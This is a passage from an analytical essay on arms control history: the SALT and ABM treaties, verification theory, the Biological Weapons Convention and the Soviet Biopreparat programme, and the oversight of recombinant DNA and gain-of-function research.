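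The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty bound allies too. West Germany and Japan could each have built a bomb, and both gave up the right. A government worried only about its enemies would have had little reason to ask this of its allies, except perhaps to keep them dependent. India considered the treaty discriminatory and refused to sign it, then tested a nuclear device in 1974.

The effort to keep allies from building nuclear weapons also gave the United States a reason to seek an edge over the Soviet Union. An ally would go without its own bomb only if it trusted an American promise to defend it, possibly with nuclear weapons. *Strategic Stability and Its Limits*, a recent essay on Cold War strategy, argues that such promises were much harder to keep if the United States accepted that the Soviet Union could destroy it in return.

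### Missile defence and the launcher freeze

Washington and Moscow negotiated limits on their own arsenals in the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT), which produced two agreements in May 1972. The first, the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, restricted missile defences. The reasoning was that neither side would start a nuclear war if the other could always strike back. A state with good missile defences might hope to strike first and stop the few missiles its enemy had left. In response, the enemy would build more missiles to overwhelm those defences.

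President Lyndon Johnson wanted to avoid that race but feared that conservatives would punish him politically if the United States held back alone, so he sought a deal with Moscow. His successor, Richard Nixon, inherited the idea, and Maurer describes how his administration disagreed about it. Secretary of State William Rogers and Gerard Smith, the chief arms control official, thought missile defence was dangerous whoever had it and wanted to ban it. Defence Secretary Melvin Laird and his deputy, David Packard, expected American electronics to produce a far better system than the Soviets could build, and wanted to deploy one called Safeguard at a dozen sites.

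In August 1969 the Senate split 50–50 on Safeguard's first phase, which survived only on the vice president's casting vote. After that vote, Laird and Packard decided that Congress would not fund 12 sites soon, so they began to favour a strict treaty that would hold the Soviets to the low level Congress would allow the United States. The two factions now supported the same limit for opposite reasons. In April 1970 the United States proposed one or two bases for each side, and the Soviets accepted the principle at once.

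Then Congress began to look more generous, and the Defence Department regretted the offer. In 1971 the department insisted on four American bases for one Soviet base. American negotiators spent most of a year on this and retreated to two for one, while the Soviets held out for equal numbers. Nixon and Henry Kissinger, his national security adviser, concluded that Moscow would accept nothing else. The treaty allowed each side two bases, later reduced to one. It also allowed research on new kinds of defence, short of testing, and let either side withdraw if its "supreme interests" required it. Laird and his allies wanted both provisions so that the United States could deploy a better system later. The United States used the withdrawal clause in 2001.

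The negotiating record shows that the Americans tried hard to secure an advantage and failed because the other side would not sign a treaty that gave them one. The text alone, with its two equal, low limits, would suggest that they were concerned about the weapons themselves rather than about who was ahead.

The second agreement froze the number of missile launchers for five years. The United States could keep 1,054 launchers for land-based intercontinental missiles, and the Soviet Union could keep 1,618. If they retired older launchers, the United States could have up to 710 launchers on submarines and the Soviet Union up to 950. The Soviet Union had more of both types, but the agreement left out bombers, in which the United States led. It also didn't limit how many warheads each missile could carry, and the Americans were ahead in putting several on one missile.

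Those offsets did not satisfy Senator Henry Jackson. When Congress approved the agreement in September 1972, it adopted his amendment asking the president to seek a future treaty that would not hold American intercontinental forces to lower levels than Soviet ones. Equal limits at any level would have met his demand. In 1974 the two governments agreed at Vladivostok on equal but very high limits, allowing each side a total of 2,400 missile launchers and bombers.

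Some motives had little to do with what the weapons could do or who was ahead. *Negotiating from Weakness, 1969–1975*, a chapter on the negotiator Paul Nitze, says Nixon and Kissinger wanted a deal before the 1972 presidential campaign and did not care much about its details. They got one, but according to *Diverting the Arms Race into the Permitted Channels*, the launcher freeze spurred the arms race and led to a sizable build-up of strategic weapons.

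### Common danger or competition by other means

Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin gave the cooperative account of such agreements in *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961). They wrote that the essence of arms control is "the recognition of the common interest" between potential enemies in the area where their conflict seems greatest. Their main example was surprise attack. If striking first gives a large advantage, a peaceful state may attack because it fears the other is about to. Both are safer if neither can destroy the other's weapons in a first strike. The ABM Treaty fits this account well, at least as Rogers and Smith understood it.

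Jervis, in *Arms Control, Stability, and Causes of War*, accepted much of this argument but noted that it treats the two states as interchangeable. If one is aggressive, the other may have good reason to want the aggressor's weapons to be vulnerable, although both would still share an interest in avoiding an accidental war. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026) is harsher. It dismisses the idea that hostile states will limit weapons they consider critical to their goals, and argues that Washington tends to overlook violations to protect the arms control process. Japan's exit from the naval treaty supports the first claim, but Japan had accepted the limits for more than a decade before leaving.

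Schelling saw two states' shared fear of war as a reason for restraint, but also as something one state could use to make the other back down. *Strategic Stability and Its Limits* recounts that during the Berlin crisis of 1961 he advised President John F. Kennedy to be ready to set off a nuclear weapon on Soviet territory as a signal of resolve.

The competitive account starts from how American officials judged proposals in private. In a 1969 memorandum to Nixon, Kissinger wrote that an agreement could preserve "'equality' at worst and a U.S. edge at best." Green, in *The Revolution that Failed* (2020), argues that the United States kept seeking military advantages throughout the SALT years, and that a decade of talks achieved little beyond caps at very high numbers, with the possible exception of the ABM Treaty. He argues that Congress was reluctant to pay for more missiles while American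 industry was good at making better ones, so Washington used arms control to limit the number of weapons and competed on their quality. Maurer, in *Competitive Arms Control*, likewise finds that American leaders used the talks to steer the competition towards areas of American strength.

Talmadge, Cunningham and colleagues (2021), in *Roundtable XXIII-11*, a set of reviews of Green's book, quote James Schlesinger, a later defence secretary, telling his British counterpart that cruise missiles were attractive partly because "they increase the problems of verification." The reviewers disagree about how much the evidence shows. Charles Glaser, whose work Green attacks, thinks the nuclear balance was sturdier than Green claims and that Green underestimates the influence of the armed services. Green replies that he went through thousands of declassified documents and found little sign that the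 military had blocked arms control. Perkovich (2021), in *Nuclear Revolution Theory Survives Attack*, complains that Green refutes a straw-man version of the theory he opposes.

The documents on Laird, Packard and Kissinger clearly show that concern about who was ahead shaped what the United States asked for, but they offer much less evidence about why it negotiated at all. Smith and Rogers wanted the low limits because they thought the technology dangerous, and without them and a sceptical Congress the Pentagon might have built its 12 sites. There is also less evidence from the Soviet side, so the competitive account mainly explains American behaviour.

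### Why inspection can block a deal

Neither account explains why these agreements covered capital ships, launchers and open-air tests but left so much else alone. Coe and Vaynman (2019) offer an explanation in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*. States could save a great deal of money by agreeing not to arm, and their failure to do so is usually attributed to fear of cheating. A state can remove that fear by allowing inspections, but Coe and Vaynman argue that it often refuses because inspectors would see too much.

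In their model one state might arm and the other might monitor it. A deal has to meet two requirements. Monitoring must be good enough to deter cheating, and it must not teach the monitoring side so much that it would rather attack or build up its own forces than keep the deal. Leaving out the discounting of future gains, the first requirement is:

[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ λG − c

Here λ is the chance that a secret attempt to arm succeeds in a given period, G is what success would be worth to the cheater, and c is the cost of trying. S is the largest reward the other side can offer for compliance, and τ is the chance that monitors catch an attempt that has not yet succeeded. The cheater loses the reward if monitors catch the attempt or if the attempt succeeds, since success reveals the new weapon.

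In an example with invented numbers, if λ is 0.2, G is 40 and c is 2, cheating is worth 0.2 × 40 − 2, or 6. If S is 10, the expected loss is 2 + 8τ, which reaches 6 when τ is 0.5. Monitors must therefore catch at least half of all attempts. If satellites and spies can do that unaided, the two states can make a deal without inspections. If they catch only a fifth, inspectors must raise the rate to half. If any inspection good enough to catch more than 40 percent would also reveal how to destroy the inspected state's forces, no deal is possible, even though both sides would gain from one. Without that exposure, a deal is always possible in the model, however tempting it is to cheat, because the inspected state can admit more inspectors until cheating is no longer worthwhile.

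The naval treaty did not need inspections because capital ships took years to build, usually in the open. The British Admiralty was confident that it would soon hear of a new one. Limits on aircraft and armies were harder to verify. A factory could switch from civilian aircraft to bombers, so any limit would have required inspectors, and Britain did not want them. Its stocks of war material had fallen so low that the First Lord of the Admiralty worried about exposing the "bareness of the cupboard." American officials feared that Japan would learn too much about the defences of the Philippines through inspections. The powers made no agreement on land or air forces.

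The same reasoning helps explain why SALT counted launchers. Satellite photographs could show missile silos but not how many warheads each missile carried. Coe and Vaynman argue that satellites made the 1972 freeze possible after a similar American proposal failed in 1964, but concern about relative gains could also explain why the Soviet Union changed its mind. In 1964 it was far behind in long-range missiles, and a freeze would have kept it there. By 1972 it had caught up in launchers.

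The 1987 treaty that eliminated the superpowers' land-based intermediate-range missiles is better evidence. These missiles were small and mobile, so satellites could not keep track of them. In the early 1980s the United States proposed inspections anywhere at any time. The Soviets rejected this, and American officials later decided they could not accept it either. The final treaty had narrower inspections that gave both states the verification they needed while revealing less. For example, a sensor at a missile factory could show whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the design of the others.

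Coe and Vaynman's third case is Iraq. Before the 2003 war, the Iraqi office responsible for hiding weapons programmes also guarded Saddam Hussein, and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. Saddam obstructed inspectors partly to stay alive, and Washington took the obstruction as proof that he had weapons. This case shows why a government might not trust a neutral inspector, even though such an inspector could in theory report only whether a state was complying.

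Using a dataset of national military capabilities, Coe and Vaynman calculate that the arms races in their three settings account for almost 40 percent of the world's military spending over two centuries. This shows that the cases are important, but not how much of the spending resulted from the problem with inspections, since rivalry and domestic politics also played a role in all of them. Their evidence is strongest on which weapons states can limit, and it explains little about how many each state gets. In 1922 states could limit ships because everyone could count them, but the ratio came from the balance of power. Coe and Vaynman also note that warships should be easier to limit than cyber weapons of similar effect, since warships are large and look nothing like civilian goods.

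### The six tests applied

In the table, "mixed" means that there is evidence for both concerns, and "unclear" means that the facts fit either one equally well.

| Agreement | Trigger | Target | Line | Foreign availability | Condition | Terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Washington Treaty, 1922** | Relative | Unclear | Relative | Unclear | Unclear | Relative |
| **Baruch Plan, 1946** | Absolute | Absolute | Absolute | Absolute | Relative | Mixed |
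| **Partial Test Ban, 1963** | Absolute | Absolute | Absolute | Absolute | Unclear | Mixed |
| **Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968** | Mixed | Mixed | Relative | Absolute | Relative | Relative |
| **ABM Treaty, 1972** | Mixed | Unclear | Absolute | Unclear | Unclear | Mixed |
| **SALT I launcher freeze, 1972** | Relative | Unclear | Relative | Unclear | Unclear | Relative |

Many of the results are unclear because of how treaties work. A rival seldom signs a limit that binds only itself, so a treaty's coverage of both parties is weak evidence of why either wanted it. Mutual restraint is just as ambiguous, since it is also consistent with a trust dilemma. Foreign availability was hardly an issue for missile defences or large missile forces, since no third country came close to matching the superpowers.

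Where a treaty draws its line and what terms it sets are more useful evidence of why states agreed to it. The test ban's line followed the danger, because it prohibited explosions that spread fallout widely and allowed those that mostly did not. The Non-Proliferation Treaty drew its line at a date that happened to suit the states already armed, although they wanted every other country to join, including friendly ones. The Baruch Plan looks like the purest case of concern about the weapons themselves rather than who was ahead, except that it failed over who would disarm first.

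### What remains in force

Most of the limits on American and Russian nuclear forces have ended. The ABM Treaty ended in 2002 and the treaty on intermediate-range missiles in 2019. New START, signed in 2010, capped each country at 1,550 deployed strategic warheads. CSBA's *Future of Arms Control In Its Past* records that the two governments extended it unconditionally for five years in 2021, although some experts had wanted a shorter extension tied to further negotiations. It expired in February 2026, and since then no treaty has limited how many nuclear weapons either country may deploy. The Partial Test Ban still forbids both countries to test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, under water or in space, and a 1967 treaty forbids them to put nuclear weapons in orbit. The Non-Proliferation Treaty obliges them not to help other countries get nuclear weapons and to negotiate in good faith towards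 giving up their own.

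## The ban on biological weapons

On 25 November 1969, President Richard Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons, which use living organisms such as anthrax bacteria to infect people, animals or crops. He did not wait for the Soviet Union to do the same. In 1972 the two countries signed a treaty that bans these weapons for all members equally, unlike the naval treaty, which set ratios, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which gives some members privileges. The Soviet Union then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history.

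### Why Nixon went first

Henry Kissinger issued Nixon's decision to the government in the National Security Council's *National Security Decision Memorandum 35* (1969). The decision covered both lethal and incapacitating biological weapons. The armed forces could continue defensive research, such as work on vaccines, but the defence secretary had to propose a way to dispose of existing stocks. None of the memorandum's terms depended on Soviet actions. According to Time's *Banning the Germs*, the Pentagon had insisted that it needed such weapons to match the Soviets, and Nixon rejected that argument.

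One reason was that almost nobody else in the government thought the weapons were useful. In a top secret summary of the options in October 1969, the staff of the National Security Council noted that a small amount of a biological agent could infect hundreds of square miles, but that its effects were hard to predict or to confine to a target. Retaliating with germs would achieve nothing, because detecting an attack and infecting the enemy in return would take too long. In an all-out nuclear war, the weapons would probably be redundant. The staff concluded that lethal biological weapons had "no clearly defined military utility" and that the political damage from a full capability would be unacceptable. Every agency opposed keeping a full capability, except possibly the Joint Chiefs of Staff.

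States gave up little by renouncing biological weapons, because the weapons were of doubtful value and a nuclear deterrent already existed. These two facts are neither absolute nor relative concerns. If biological weapons add little to a nuclear arsenal, a rival that keeps them gains little, so states have less reason to worry about falling behind.

Nixon's treatment of chemical weapons in the same memorandum suggests how much this mattered. The National Security Council staff believed that the Soviet Union was ahead of the United States in chemical warfare in Europe. They also saw a case for using nerve gas on the battlefield, where it acts fast and forces enemy troops into masks and heavy clothing. Nixon renounced the first use of chemical weapons but did not disarm alone, keeping a stockpile for deterrence and retaliation.

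Another argument for renunciation was clearly about relative power, although it concerned weaker states more than the Soviet Union. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who advised the government, describes it in the Statecraft interview *How to Ban Biological Weapons*. In 1963 he visited Fort Detrick, the army's biological weapons centre in Maryland, and asked a colonel why the army made anthrax there. The colonel replied that it would be cheaper than nuclear weapons. Meselson concluded that the United States should want the opposite, since its interest was "to keep strategic weapons so expensive that nobody could afford them but us." A cheap weapon of mass killing would cancel much of the military advantage American wealth had bought.

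In *Biological warfare* (Issues in Science and Technology), the arms control specialist Jonathan Tucker also found it plausible that American planners feared a "poor man's atomic bomb". He suggested that Nixon's renunciation sent a misleading message that such weapons were not worth the effort, even though secret American field trials had shown that they could kill on a huge scale. But the staff also doubted the weapons' usefulness in their summary, which was top secret and so could not have been meant to mislead foreign governments. They knew how deadly the weapons were. They noted that the weapons were inexpensive and that virtually any industrial nation could make them, but they did not base their case on this. The evidence that fear of cheap weapons moved Nixon himself is therefore weaker than the evidence that his officials saw little use for them.

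Public pressure is better documented. American forces were using herbicides and tear gas in Vietnam, where the war was at its height. *The Nixon Administration's Decision to End U.S. Biological Warfare Programs* (Wampler, 2001), a collection of declassified papers, shows that Defence Secretary Melvin Laird asked for a review in April 1969 because he expected growing criticism. The day after the announcement, Nixon had Kissinger tell the White House staff that Lyndon Johnson could not have achieved it. Moral objections to germ warfare are absolute, because they apply to any country that wages it. Nixon's wish for credit was neither absolute nor relative, but it gave him a political reason to act on those objections.

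The dispute over toxins shows this pressure. Toxins are poisons made by living things, though chemists can synthesise some of them. The Joint Chiefs wanted to keep them, and Kissinger, in his paper for Nixon, favoured a middle course of banning only toxins made by organisms. Meselson, in his own paper, borrowed a line from a newspaper editorial asking how the president could renounce nerve gas only to accept botulism. In February 1970 Nixon renounced all toxin weapons. Kissinger later told Meselson that the section of Meselson's paper on the president's authority and credibility was the only part that mattered to him. Meselson was 94 when he gave this account and had been an advocate in the dispute, but it fits what Wampler found about Nixon's interest in publicity.

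Scientists mattered partly because they gave officials usable arguments. In October 1969, Lee DuBridge, Nixon's science adviser, wrote to Kissinger supporting a study by the president's advisory committee that recommended renouncing the weapons and destroying the stocks. Meselson, a friend of Kissinger's, gave him Michael Crichton's novel *The Andromeda Strain*, about a deadly organism from space. Kissinger passed it to Nixon and reported that it made a big impression.

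In his public statement, Nixon used the absolute argument, warning that biological weapons could have uncontrollable consequences and might cause global epidemics. The secret summary also described the weapons as uncontrollable, but treated this mainly as a military defect. Most of the agents in the American arsenal, including anthrax, do not readily spread from person to person, so the danger of a global epidemic was a good reason to forbid future weapons but a weaker reason to destroy the existing ones.

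### A treaty without inspectors

Britain presented a draft treaty on biological weapons in Geneva in August 1969. The Soviet Union wanted to ban chemical weapons at the same time. The State Department's *Chemical and Biological Warfare; Geneva Protocol; Biological Weapons Convention*, an index of declassified records, lists a conversation about the Soviet proposal between Secretary of State William Rogers and Andrei Gromyko, by then Soviet foreign minister. In March 1971 Moscow accepted a treaty on biological weapons alone, and the superpowers agreed on a text that summer. The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972 and took effect in March 1975.

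Members of the Biological Weapons Convention promise never to develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire germs or toxins in kinds or amounts that they cannot justify by a peaceful purpose. They also give up weapons and equipment designed to deliver such agents, and may not help anyone else acquire them. The ban depends on purpose and does not list forbidden organisms, so a laboratory may grow anthrax to test a vaccine but not to fill a bomb. The ban therefore covers organisms that nobody had discovered or designed in 1972, but an inspector would have to judge what the owner of a culture intends to do with it.

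The Convention has no inspectors. A member that suspects another of a violation can consult that country or complain to the United Nations Security Council, where both superpowers had a veto. The United States could accept this because it had already given up the weapons and expected little harm from a violation. The National Security Council staff had described the biological threat as "unclear, undefined and undetectable", so they had little reason to think that inspections would find much. The Soviet Union had long resisted foreign inspectors on its territory, and we now know that it had a secret biological weapons program.

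In Coe and Vaynman's model, using the same invented numbers as before but no monitoring, a state will comply only if a successful secret effort would be worth 20 or less to it, half the prize assumed earlier. A treaty without verification can therefore work among states that see little value in the weapon. American officials thought this was true of every state. According to the summary, no nation was known to consider biological warfare even an important link to its security.

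### The Soviet programme and Sverdlovsk

The Soviet Union expanded its biological weapons work soon after signing the ban. In the early 1970s it created Biopreparat, an organization that posed as a civilian drug and vaccine enterprise and concealed much of the weapons research. Defectors, including Biopreparat's former deputy director Ken Alibek, said the whole programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people at dozens of sites. New Paradigms Forum's *Biosecurity, Biological Weapons Nonproliferation, and Their Future* reports defectors' claims that the programme made weapons from tularemia, glanders and Marburg virus, and that it reportedly created a highly virulent new form of anthrax.

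In April 1979, anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. After the Soviet Union collapsed, Meselson led a team that interviewed families and mapped where the victims had been. Most had been in a narrow zone downwind of the laboratory, and farm animals had died farther along the same line. The team documented at least 66 deaths. New Paradigms Forum puts the number at more than 100, and the true number is hard to establish because the security service had seized hospital records.

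In 1992 President Boris Yeltsin admitted that the Soviet programme had continued in violation of the Convention, and said the military had caused the outbreak. That September, Russia, the United States and Britain agreed to visit one another's sites. The arrangement broke down within a few years, and Russia never opened its main military laboratories. New Paradigms Forum argues that Russia has shown no sign of ending the programme and has never properly declared that it did.

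Soviet leaders may have believed that the Americans were cheating too. Wampler lists some grounds for that suspicion. In 1964 the retired head of the American programme had said that spreading brucellosis bacteria over the Soviet Union could stop an invasion of Western Europe. Nixon's order allowed research into the offensive properties of germs where defence required it. And in 1975 Senate hearings revealed that the Central Intelligence Agency had kept a small stock of agents and toxins, including 100 grams of anthrax, in violation of Nixon's ban. In a trust dilemma, such suspicion can lead even a state that prefers mutual restraint to keep a reserve. But suspicion does not easily explain a programme as large as the Soviet one, and Biopreparat was already at work before the hearings.

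### Shared danger or a weapon of little use

The first of two possible explanations for the ban's success is that even enemies can accept an equal prohibition when the danger is common to all. Biological weapons have not become widespread in the half-century since 1972, and CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) credits the Convention with a major part in this. Revulsion against using disease as a weapon does not depend on which state is ahead, and Tucker (2002), in *In the Shadow of Anthrax*, calls it innate and gives it as one reason disease has rarely been used in war.

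Soviet conduct is very hard to reconcile with a strong version of this explanation. The government had seen its own weapon kill its own citizens, about as clear a demonstration of shared danger as possible, and it continued its weapons program for more than a decade. The evidence still fits a weaker version, in which the danger and the revulsion were enough to get an equal ban signed and to make a violator conceal what it was doing, but not enough to make it comply.

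The second explanation is that the ban held only where governments expected little advantage from the weapon. This fits the American record well, including Nixon's decision to keep chemical weapons. It can also explain the Soviet programme if Soviet planners valued biological weapons more than American planners did. But this reasoning is nearly circular, because the main evidence that Soviet planners saw an advantage is that they cheated. We have a secret American assessment from before the decision, but no Soviet evidence that is as direct.

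The second explanation also fits poorer states badly. If germs are a poor man's atomic bomb, countries without nuclear weapons should have been the most tempted to develop them, but as far as anyone knows, most have not. According to *Putting Teeth in the Biological Weapons Convention*, in Issues in Science and Technology, the American official John Bolton accused six states of violations at a conference of the Convention's members in late 2001 and said there were others he would not name. One of the six was Iraq, where American searchers found no biological weapons after the 2003 invasion.

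Low expected advantage seems to me a better explanation than shared danger for which states complied when nobody could check. The shared danger explains why the terms could be equal. If so, the ban rests partly on a judgment about technology, and that judgment could change. In 1969 the staff objected that germs were unreliable and hard to control, and better biological engineering might fix both problems. Frederico Meyer, the Brazilian ambassador who chairs the current talks on the Convention, opened the August 2026 session by pointing to reports that AI had designed viruses not previously seen in nature.

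### The search for verification

Members spent the later 1990s negotiating a protocol, an additional treaty to set up monitoring and compliance procedures. The administration of George W. Bush rejected it in July 2001. Wampler records that officials doubted it could verify compliance and feared it would expose biodefence research and confidential business information. Coe and Vaynman describe a similar problem, in which inspections reveal a great deal without detecting enough violations. Bolton later called the protocol "dead" and offered nine voluntary measures instead, including national laws against possessing biological weapons.

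The business objection to inspections may have been weaker than it looked. Meselson recalls asking Roy Vagelos, a former head of the drug company Merck, about them. Vagelos said he would welcome inspections at factories, because a drug's price has little to do with the cost of making it and a competitor who copied a process could be sued. He would not have opened his research laboratories. This is only one executive's view, however, and inspectors might most want to see the research laboratories.

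That autumn, letters containing anthrax killed five Americans. According to reports at the time, the powder closely resembled what the American programme had once made, and the Federal Bureau of Investigation later concluded that a scientist at Fort Detrick had sent the letters. A state's own defensive laboratories can thus endanger it, whatever its rivals do.

Verification returned to the formal agenda in 2022, when members set up a working group to strengthen the Convention. On 23 September 2025, President Donald Trump told the UN General Assembly that his administration would lead an international effort to enforce the treaty by "pioneering an AI verification system that everyone can trust." He justified this by blaming reckless experiments abroad for the COVID-19 pandemic. This is an absolute concern about accidents, though directed at other countries' laboratories. In *For Bioweapons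 Experts, Trump's UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity*, Fluegel (2025) urged members to use the political opening and worry less about the details.

The proposal had few details. According to The Trench's *A very thin gruel, indeed* (2026), Trump spent less than two minutes of a 58-minute speech on the subject, and his government published no plan. At the December 2025 talks in Geneva, the American delegation held a lunchtime event but submitted no working paper on the idea. At the event, Under Secretary of State Thomas DiNanno suggested that AI could help countries complete their voluntary declarations, flag worrying research, monitor supply chains and screen DNA orders. He mentioned verification only in his last paragraph and did not connect it with AI.

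Such tools might detect when a country's declarations do not match its purchases or scientific publications. But they would have little to analyse from a military laboratory that publishes nothing, and Biopreparat had a plausible civilian purpose to declare, so someone would still have to inspect facilities in person.

Members disagree about how binding any such access should be. In February 2026 they were split between making every verification measure legally binding and combining binding measures with voluntary ones, according to CBW Events' *The closure of the Eighth Session and some reflections* (2026). In August the United States raised questions about the words "legally-binding" in the draft. India wanted any verification to apply equally to all members. Russia and Iran had objected to the direction of the text in earlier sessions, and because the group decides by consensus, any one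 government can block the text.

By the second day of the August session, members had provisionally agreed on 90.6 percent of the text, though any member could still withdraw its consent until the whole report was settled. The rest included some of the hardest questions, such as who may restrict exports of biological materials and equipment. NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) describes a dispute between states that want easier access for peaceful uses and states that want to keep the right to refuse exports. The working group has one session left, from 7 to 11 December 2026, before it reports to a review conference in 2027.

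### How the ban fares on the six tests

| Test | American renunciation, 1969 | Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 |
|---|---|---|
| **Trigger** | Unclear: public criticism prompted the review | Unclear: a Soviet change of position allowed agreement |
| **Target** | Absolute: it bound America's own forces | Absolute: it covers allies and rivals alike |
| **Line** | Absolute: no biological weapons at all | Absolute: no biological weapons at all |
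| **Foreign availability** | Absolute: others could make them, and Washington backed a wider ban | Absolute: any state may join |
| **Condition** | Absolute: Moscow did not have to follow | Unclear: members give up the weapons together |
| **Terms** | Unclear: Nixon asked for nothing in return | Mixed: an equal ban that leaves nuclear weapons alone |

The 1969 decision gives the clearest absolute result so far on the condition test. But most of Nixon's officials did not want the weapons he gave up, and restraint is stronger evidence when a state gives up something it wants. His order would have been stronger evidence if he had also given up nerve gas.

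The tests also compare a state with its main rival, so they can miss the concern about relative power that Meselson described. If no one has biological weapons, countries that can afford nuclear weapons keep their advantage over countries that cannot. A government that cared only about that advantage could have supported the same ban on the same equal terms, and wanted every poor country to sign it.

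## Rules on hazardous biological research

The Biological Weapons Convention allows scientists to work with dangerous organisms for peaceful purposes, but an organism that escapes from such research can also start an epidemic. Since the 1970s, scientists and governments have written separate rules to address that danger. Most of these rules apply to laboratories in the country that wrote them, so they show how far a government will restrict its own country's research. Biotechnology is also a large industry, and many officials in Washington think the United States must stay ahead of China in it.

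### Asilomar

In the early 1970s biologists learned to make recombinant DNA by joining DNA from different organisms. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, linked DNA from a monkey tumour virus to DNA from a virus that infects bacteria, and planned to put the result into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Colleagues asked what would happen if the bacteria escaped and carried tumour genes into people. *Asilomar Across the Atlantic* describes an evening in Sicily in 1971 when Berg and about 80 others discussed the hazards until midnight. Berg put off the experiment.

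In July 1974 Berg and other leading biologists published a letter asking scientists to hold off on two kinds of experiment. As *Asilomar, Gene Cloning’s Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* explains, one would give bacteria a type of resistance that their species did not already have, and the other would join genes from animal viruses to plasmids, small rings of DNA that bacteria copy and pass on. Nobody had fallen ill, so the biologists acted on a suspicion. According to the National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981*, scientists had never before voluntarily suspended experiments in a new field.

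More than 140 scientists from 13 countries met at Asilomar, in California, in February 1975 to decide whether to end the pause. Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1975) reported in *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* that most of the work should go ahead, with containment matched as closely as possible to the estimated risk. They described four levels of containment. The lowest required little more than laboratory coats and a ban on eating at the bench, while the highest required air locks, showers and filtered exhaust air. Experiments joining DNA from bacteria that already swap genes in nature could use the lowest level. DNA from warm-blooded animals might contain hidden viruses, so it needed the third level and weakened bacteria that would grow poorly outside the laboratory. The scientists deferred a few experiments, including copying the genes for toxins.

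Because nobody knew the real risks, the participants wanted protection to be strict at first and then revised as evidence came in. They also agreed to give improved safety strains to any interested investigator. A scientist worried mainly about rivals would have had reason to withhold such a strain, because its owner could safely do experiments that others could not.

Scientists made these promises. *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences* (Imperiale and Casadevall, 2025) contrasts Asilomar with the Biological Weapons Convention, which states negotiated. How governments used the Asilomar principles is better evidence of governments' concerns than the principles themselves.

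### Why the American guidelines loosened

In June 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, issued guidelines that set four physical standards for laboratories, P1 to P4, and three grades of safety for the bacteria, EK1 to EK3. In an EK2 strain, no more than one cell in 100 million could preserve the inserted DNA outside the laboratory. Researchers could use a lower grade of laboratory if they used safer bacteria, and vice versa. To copy random pieces of monkey DNA, for example, they needed either a P4 laboratory with EK2 bacteria or a P3 laboratory with EK3 bacteria. Laboratories that took NIH money had to follow the guidelines, while private companies could choose whether to.

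The NIH finished its first large revision of the recombinant DNA guidelines in December 1978. It relaxed them much further in the early 1980s, and other industrial countries did the same at about the same time. The pause and the guidelines together probably delayed the research by no more than two or three years.

New evidence gave the NIH good grounds for this. At a meeting in Falmouth, Massachusetts, in 1977, specialists in gut bacteria concluded that the usual laboratory strain of *E. coli* was too weak to become an epidemic germ, even with inserted DNA. Wallace Rowe, Malcolm Martin and their colleagues then tested one of the original fears directly by putting the DNA of polyoma, a virus that readily infects mice, into *E. coli* and giving the bacteria to mice. The mice almost never became infected.

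Competition also pushed toward looser rules. In 1978 a Harvard team led by Walter Gilbert flew to a high-containment laboratory in Britain to try to copy the human insulin gene. American companies wanted to manufacture insulin and other drugs in bacteria, and they warned that strict rules would send the work abroad. The historian Susan Wright, who compared American and British policy, argues that officials and scientists presented the safety evidence selectively. In her account, the meetings focused on whether the bacteria could cause an epidemic and gave less attention to other hazards, such as harm to laboratory workers.

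The evidence on *E. coli* seems to me to explain better than competition which rules the NIH relaxed. The agency removed most controls on work with weakened bacteria but kept special reviews for genes that make potent toxins and for some transfers of drug resistance. Competition better explains how quickly the agency relaxed its rules and why it began to let companies exceed a 10-litre limit on bacterial cultures. Similar changes abroad don't show which explanation is right, because foreign governments were reading the same experiments and were also worried about losing business.

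### Making pathogens more dangerous

A gain of function is any genetic change that gives an organism a new or stronger ability. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research with Pathogens*, the term entered public debate in 2011 because of two NIH-funded projects on H5N1 bird flu. H5N1 had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it but rarely spread between people. Ron Fouchier's group in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's in Wisconsin altered the virus until it passed through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as humans do. They wanted to learn which changes might let the virus start a pandemic.

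American biosecurity advisers first asked the journals to leave out key details, then accepted publication of revised papers, which appeared in 2012. The Dutch government required Fouchier to get an export licence before publishing. Flu researchers meanwhile voluntarily stopped such experiments for about a year. Yandell reported in *Regulating Dangerous Research* that they had just resumed when the United States published new rules in February 2013.

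Accidents in American government laboratories prompted a stronger response. In the summer of 2014 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention disclosed that it might have exposed dozens of its staff to live anthrax. It had also sent another laboratory a mild flu virus contaminated with H5N1. That October the government paused funding for experiments expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses deadlier or more contagious. It lifted the pause in December 2017 and introduced a review of proposed experiments likely to create a pathogen that could cause a pandemic.

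A wider policy followed in May 2024. Science's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024) attributes it to the COVID-19 pandemic and to concern about American-funded experiments on bat viruses in Wuhan, China. More studies would need special review, though fewer than under an earlier proposal. It was due to take effect on 6 May 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. On 5 May, President Trump signed an order to replace it.

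### From review to prohibition

The White House order *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025) suspended federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" at home until officials wrote a new policy. It also ended funding for such research in "countries of concern", naming China, and in other countries without adequate oversight. The accompanying fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Achieves Improved Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025), also names Iran. Trump blamed the previous administration for lax oversight at home and for funding research in China, where, he said, the United States could not expect enforcement of biosafety rules.

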